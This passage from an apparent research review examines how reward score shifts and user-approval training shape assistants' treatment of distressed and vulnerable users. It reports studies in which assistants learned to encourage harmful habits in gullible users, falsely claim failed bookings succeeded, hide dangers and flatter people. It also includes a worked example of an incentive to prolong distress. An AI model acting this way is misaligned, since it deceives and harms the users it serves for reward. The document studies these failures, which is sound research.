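The third remedy compares each group's replies under their own prompt. The gap is one point in both situations (4 against 5 in the first, 5 against 6 in the second), so in the first situation this remedy would try to correct an assistant that already gives both people the same advice. The fourth remedy compares the two rows under the woman's prompt and then under the man's. Both gaps are zero in the first situation and one point in the second, so it corrects the assistant only in the second.

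The correction adjusts the credit given to individual replies. When replies written for a group score higher under that group's prompt than the other group's replies do, the correction lowers the credit for those that scored above their group's average under that prompt and raises it for replies that scored above average under the other group's prompt. In the second situation, suppose half of the replies to the woman contain a remark about women and score 6 under her prompt and 5 under the man's, while the other half score 4 under hers and 5 under his. Ordinary GRPO gives the two halves +1 and −1. With the researchers' chosen correction strength of 0.1, these values become about +0.9 and −0.9.

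The remark still increases the reward, but by slightly less. In this example, the correction would be too small to reverse the preference even if nearly all the replies contained such remarks. This fits the results of the real experiment, where the fourth remedy got the highest scores for open-ended replies and its remaining failures were mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers. On the Medicare question, the assistant trained with this remedy gave both grandmothers similar advice. All the remedies slowed the growth of bias while reaching about the same reward as ordinary GRPO, but none returned the assistant to its original level of bias.

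After training with the fourth remedy, replies written for the prompt's own group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than replies written for the other group, depending on the group. At the start, the comparable averages were about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, but these cover only replies without racial or gendered words. Doubling the correction to 0.2 narrowed the gap on DiscrimEval further but also reduced the reward and the quality of the open-ended replies.

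### What would change for distress

About two thirds of the pairs for race and gender are invariant. If each pair were instead a panicked and a calm version of the same message, many more would probably be dependent, because the reply should differ. The labels would also fit less well. The anxious student and the confident one need the same mathematics but perhaps not the same opening sentence, so their pair is invariant in content and dependent in tone.

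The four criteria could be applied separately to such pairs. The criterion of assuming the same ability should carry over, since a student who panics hasn't become worse at the subject and shouldn't get a simpler explanation unless he asks for one, but the criterion of keeping the same warmth should not. For dependent pairs, the researchers used a different set of criteria, which gives a reply at most 1 point out of 4 for tone if it follows a stereotype, such as more reassurance for women. But a good reply to someone who has just described a panic attack may need more reassurance.

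The remedies would also apply to fewer prompts. In a second set of runs, Demir and colleagues trained on invariant and dependent pairs together, along with prompts that mention no group, and applied the remedies only to the invariant pairs. They used the ordinary reward for dependent pairs because there is no single definition of how two replies should differ. The quality of replies to dependent pairs fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to its starting level with the remedies. However, the model trained with the fourth remedy answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer treated the groups differently, and the gap on DiscrimEval grew as large as under ordinary GRPO.

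If most pairs about distress were dependent, this approach would leave most of the training to the reward model's own ranking of replies. Different reward models can rank replies to the same user differently, and making one model treat two users alike can't resolve that difference.

There is also a technical obstacle, because the fourth remedy needs a rule that adapts a reply to the other version of the prompt. For gender, swapping words such as "she" and "he" is usually enough, but no list of word swaps turns a good reply to a panicking person into an equally good reply to a calm one. A language model could rewrite the replies, but its output would then determine what counts as equally good.

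Applying the remedy anyway could do harm, because it penalises replies that score well only for the group they were written for. "It makes sense that you're panicking" should score well only for someone who is panicking. Training with the remedy would push the assistant towards replies that suit both groups moderately well.

Assistants may already adapt too little to who is asking. Kempermann and colleagues found that an LLM judge rated the same advice as less safe for vulnerable clients. In a second study, they included one, three or five facts about the client in the questions, using either the facts professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or those ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither kind fully closed the gap between ratings made with and without knowledge of the client. The study concerns money and health, so it is only indirect evidence about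 distress, but it suggests that telling an assistant about a problem doesn't guarantee a suitable reply.

A training experiment on distress could still use much of this design. Researchers could take two reward models that rank reassurance and practical steps differently, train the same starting model with each, and count how often the resulting assistants open with reassurance when users are panicked and when they are calm. A third run without the training prompts about distress would show how much of the difference came from those prompts and how much carried over from other training conversations.

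### When a score shift decides who is in the training data

GRPO ignores score shifts, but methods that use the raw score do not. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a simple one, in which the assistant learns from a reply only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold t:

loss = −log π(y|x) if r(x, y) > t, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold is the same for every prompt, so score shifts affect which replies pass. The profile experiment by Harry and colleagues suggests how large this effect could be, if scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every user and the threshold passes 30% of replies when the prompt contains no profile. The card for the distressed user lowered Skywork's scores by 1.12 standard deviations, so only about 5% of replies to that user would pass. The same card raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations,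 so about 59% would pass. These percentages are rough, and real prompts from distressed users don't include a profile card. But with a fixed threshold, shifts in opposite directions would make the two reward models pass very different shares of replies, even if they ranked every pair of replies identically.

The same 2023 work also describes a method that keeps all the replies and weights each one by exp(r(x, y)/β). A shift of c points in the scores for a prompt multiplies the weight of every reply to it by exp(c/β). At β = 1, the 0.24-point shift that Demir and colleagues measured would give replies to the white or male version about 27% more weight. At β = 0.1, it would give them 11 times as much, so the assistant would learn mostly from conversations with one group, even if the reward model ranked replies the same way for both.

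Developers select training data by reward score. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a language model that evaluates other models' output, compared training sets chosen at random with sets of the same size chosen by reward models. The selection helped a lot with some datasets and less with others. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a study of training directly on preference pairs, uses reward scores as a single measure of quality for replies from different sources. It acknowledges that these scores are imperfectly calibrated, but reports that selecting data with a reward model gave better results than selecting with an LLM judge. That is a sensible practical argument, but results can improve on average even when the selection discards most conversations with one kind of user.

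Subtracting each prompt's average score before selecting replies, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did, would remove the shift, but a developer could then no longer discard prompts for which every reply is bad. If an assistant generally answers distressed people badly, a fixed threshold might rightly reject all of those replies, while choosing the best reply to each prompt would train the next assistant on the least bad of them. A practical compromise would be to compare how many conversations with distressed and calm users pass the filter, then have people read a sample of the rejected ones.

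## What training on user approval does to vulnerable users

In the experiment on race and gender, a reward model scored single replies to fixed prompts, so the assistant's replies could not affect later prompts. Developers can also train assistants on user approval, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The user then supplies the score, and in a longer conversation the assistant's earlier replies affect the user's state when they rate later ones. Some users approve of replies that are bad for them; for example, a man who wants permission to drink may well prefer a reply that gives it.

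### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations, and trained it in four settings.

| Setting | The user | What the assistant learned |
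|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action-advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the dangers |
| Political-questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

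Other language models played the users and predicted how satisfied those users would be, so the scores came from LLM judges rather than reward models trained on human preferences. In each round, the researchers marked the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as good and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad, then trained the assistant with KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

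In those runs, every user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave positive feedback to harmful encouragement, and their background in the prompt suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. "Non-gameable" users gave better feedback, and their background suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the prompt didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

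The formula for the optimal policy has no term for how often a kind of prompt occurs, which helps explain why such a small share was enough. Rarity can slow learning, but it protects a group only if the assistant doesn't learn to distinguish that group from other users or is trained on too few examples of it.

The ranking of replies changed between users, since the simulated raters preferred encouragement for one group and caution for the other. This is the best argument so far for something like Harry and colleagues' state-invariance, because a scorer that ranked replies the same way for gullible and independent users could not have taught the assistant to tell them apart. The shared ranking would also have to be good, since the assistant gave bad advice to everybody when all the users approved of it.

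Applying the result to distressed users is an inference, because gullibility and dependence aren't the same as distress. The therapy-talk conversations lasted only one turn, so the assistant never had to respond to a user it had just encouraged. In action-advice, the user acted on the advice and then kept talking. Simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could give later replies higher ratings, a design the researchers call unrealistic.

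### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to the training. In therapy-talk this reduced the harm very little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the assistant's results on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have thought the remedy had worked. With 2% of users gameable and no remedy, the benchmark scores were no different from those of the original model.

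The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed. This is probably because slightly more encouraging replies kept scoring higher than slightly more cautious ones, and the assistant extended the pattern. In booking-assistance, the vetoes stopped the assistant from falsely reporting successful bookings, but it began to ask users whether they really wanted to travel.

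### Eleven models and a different training method

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. A separate judge rated how harmful each reply was on a ten-point scale, and they compared the ratings for gameable and non-gameable users.

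Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk (the rank correlation between size and the gap was −.84) but more in action-advice and the political questions (.81 and .72). Further experiments traced this reversal to differences between the settings. The therapy-talk prompt gave the assistant a therapeutic role and stated that the user was insecure and easily persuaded. In the other two settings, the assistant had a general role and had to infer what the user wanted from the style of the message, which larger models may do better.

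In therapy-talk, larger models also got high scores from gameable users with replies that were much less harmful, possibly because of their tone or personal detail. The training method may also have mattered. The researchers used GRPO, which mostly reinforces what the assistant already tends to write. The 2024 method picked the conversations with extreme scores from a large pool, so a single unusual and harmful reply could become a training example. If that pool mixed both kinds of user, a shift in scores could also have determined whose conversations counted as good.

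There are two reasons to be cautious about these gaps. Eshuijs and colleagues summarised each training run by its largest gap, and the largest value in a noisy series tends to be positive even when the true gap is zero. In action-advice, the users may also ask for different things. In the published example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, while a new parent asks for healthy ways to manage stress. The parent's question gives an assistant little opportunity to recommend cigarettes, regardless of what it has learned about users who seek validation.

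### Why score shifts matter over several turns

A score shift is harmless in any training that compares replies to the same prompt, but not in training that adds up scores over a conversation. For example, a scorer might give 1.0 for every turn with a distressed user and 0.5 for every turn with a calm one, whatever the assistant writes.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Total |
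|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress continues | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Relief after turn 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

This scorer gives all replies within a turn the same score, so single-turn training would leave the assistant unchanged. But over five turns, an assistant that keeps the user distressed scores two points higher than one that helps immediately.

To see why the shift no longer cancels, write x₁ for the prompt at turn 1, x₂ for the prompt at turn 2, and so on, where each prompt includes the whole conversation up to that point. The shifts add

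c(x₁) + c(x₂) + c(x₃) + c(x₄) + c(x₅)

to the total. The assistant can't influence c(x₁), which cancels as before. But x₂ includes the assistant's first reply and the user's reaction to it, so c(x₂) depends on what the assistant wrote. GRPO wouldn't remove the effect either. If it compared four conversations with the same opening and totals of 5, 5, 3 and 3, the standardised rewards would be +1, +1, −1 and −1.

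The example works only if training credits early replies with later scores, the assistant can affect whether the user calms down, and the conversation lasts five turns in both cases. If each turn without relief carried a 26% chance that the user would leave, prolonging the distress would earn about 3.0 on average, the same as relieving it. But if a relieved user left after turn 2, relief would earn 1.5.

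The last assumption is that all replies in the same turn score equally. A real reward model might score a comforting reply higher than one that keeps the user upset. If the assistant delays relief by one turn, it loses that margin now and gains 0.5 points on the next turn, so delaying raises its total score only if the margin is below 0.5. The risk therefore depends on how large the score shift is compared with the reward model's ordinary preference for good replies.

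If the scorer is reversed, so that distressed turns score 0.5 and calm turns score 1.0, prolonging the distress totals 2.5 and relieving it totals 4.5. This incentive is clearly better, although an assistant could also reach the higher total by changing the subject until the user stopped mentioning the problem. Two reward models that ranked every pair of replies identically could train assistants with quite different habits, just because one scores distressed turns higher and the other scores calm turns higher.

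No known study has shown this happening with a standard reward model. ArmoRM gave higher scores with profiles, but that experiment had no later turns. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps in exploratory runs. The training was unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They suspect their method was too weak an optimiser, so the result neither confirms nor rules out the incentive.

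### Approval from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on users' reactions to the company's chatbot. The model predicts the probability that a user will mark a reply with a heart, which happens for about 0.1% of replies.

Training on hearts directly teaches a reward model how high its scores should be, while training on pairs of replies does not. Some conversations attract more hearts whatever the reply. Hearts were especially common when users were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. If lonely users gave more hearts, the model would learn to score replies to them higher, and those higher scores would be accurate predictions. Meta's training kept the best of four replies to the same prompt, so raising all four scores equally would not have changed which reply it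 kept. The increase would not cancel out if a developer used the same scores over whole conversations.

In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on predicted heart reactions raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests. With too much weight on hearts, the assistant began to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation. All these figures are averages over users, so they can't show whether distressed people got worse replies.

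The best-known case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company wrote that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

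The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, instead emphasises that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

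Those are inferences about the cause, and OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the user ratings, which would have tested the explanation. Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that training had rewarded.

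OpenAI released an assistant that was too agreeable after adding user ratings to its training. It gave examples of behaviour that could harm vulnerable people, but published no measurements of such harm. It also published no comparison between vulnerable users and others, so the case doesn't show that the assistant treated them differently.

### Users who privately want validation

An assistant can single people out only if it can tell who they are. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) tested what happens when it can't. It used a method from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026), in which a language model plays users with private goals and reports how they feel. The reward is the user's emotion score at the end of the conversation, so five distressed turns earn no more than one. This removes the incentive to prolong distress in the example above, but the assistant can still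 raise the score by telling people what they want to hear.

In the original method, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different shares of these users, from none to 50%. They then gave the assistant 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The Reddit community had judged half of these people to be at fault. LLM judges recorded how often the assistant told a poster that they weren't in the wrong without naming any fault. Two human annotators checked a sample of 150 replies.

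Before training, the assistant endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault and 61% of those who weren't. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of training users who sought validation raised the endorsement rate for writers at fault by about three points according to one judge and four according to another. When no training users sought validation, that rate stayed roughly the same.

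The assistant might have lost the ability to recognise fault, or it might just have become readier to endorse everyone. Signal-detection theory separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of not-at-fault authors whom the assistant endorses, F the share of at-fault authors, and z the function that converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

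A higher d′ means that the assistant distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means that it endorses people more readily. The shares before training give d′ = 0.69 and c = 0.07. According to one judge, raising the share of validation-seeking users from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Applied to the starting values, these changes imply that the assistant would endorse about 79% of the authors who weren't at fault and 50% of those who were. It still distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, but it endorsed both more readily.

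Asking for honesty didn't help much. Endorsement rose by 11 points among at-fault authors who asked the assistant to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 among those who didn't ask. Most of the effect also remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation, using a rubric that didn't include agreement. The rater couldn't see the users' goals, but it could see their pleased reactions. An ordinary reward model that reads several turns of conversation might pick up users' wish for validation in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

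When the assistant was told the user's goal during training, it behaved much more like the one in the 2024 simulations. It endorsed at least 96% of the authors who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault authors less often than before training. It therefore targeted users who wanted validation when goals were stated, but endorsed everyone more often when goals were hidden. Distress is often obvious from a message, so distressed users may be closer to users whose goals are stated. But a person who wants validation isn't necessarily distressed, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone was harmed. It also used simulated users, and the size of several effects varied between training runs.

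Zhang and colleagues tested assistants that other groups had trained for empathy and released. Five of the six they could use were more likely than their base models to endorse writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. They had predicted this for two of the assistants, and only one clearly confirmed the prediction. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the training experiment because the assistants differ from their base models in several ways.

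*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for the same emotion-reward method, based on 480 conversations with simulated users who gaslighted the assistant, escalated the conflict or demanded unconditional validation. An assistant trained this way scored 0.963 for its effect on users' emotions, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations broke down. It was not measurably better at tracking how the user felt (p = .650).

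By the simulator's own measure, the trained assistant treated difficult users better, so this result doesn't show worse treatment of vulnerable users. But that measure is close to what the assistant was trained to maximise, so it can't show whether the replies were honest or good for anyone in the long run. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a related experiment in which training with an empathy reward raised the same Qwen model's score on a counselling benchmark from 3.59 to 3.92 but didn't correct its sycophancy.

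### Agreement in preference data and user profiles

Sycophancy could also come from sources other than training on live approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in ordinary preference data, in the instructions given to LLM judges, and in the user profiles that some assistants receive. The paper counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification.

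For preference data, they calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The differences, measured in percentage points, are small overall, and much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. But the datasets differ when a user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. People clearly preferred the more agreeable reply in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, but slightly preferred the less agreeable one in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. Reward models trained on these two datasets might therefore rank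 replies to a mistaken user in opposite order. This is an inference, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any reward models on the data.

Reassuring a user can also require disagreeing with them. When the anxious student says he isn't cut out for his subject, a reward model that favoured agreement could score a reassuring reply lower than one that agreed with him.

The researchers tested the instructions given to LLM judges by training a small Llama model with GRPO. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model turn each into scoring criteria. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. Training on criteria that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for criteria that emphasised the opposite.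 The gap was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points. When the researchers used 20 values chosen at random, emphasising a value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the average gap for the 20 they picked doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

User profiles had a larger effect. Across 14 assistants, putting a matching profile directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so adding profile text alone doesn't explain the increase. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured what assistants wrote, not how reward models scored it.

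The study's closest result to a finding about validation-seeking personas concerns how open users seemed to disagreement. When given no user profile, the assistants agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed less open. They did so for 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness, 16.6% of those that signalled moderate openness, and 14.0% of those that signalled high openness. Distressed users may or may not be among the least open. Some of the messages did use emotional pressure, but when two other language models checked a sample, they agreed that the intended tactic was the dominant one in only 23.3% of cases. The labels are therefore too imprecise to isolate the effect of a user's distress.
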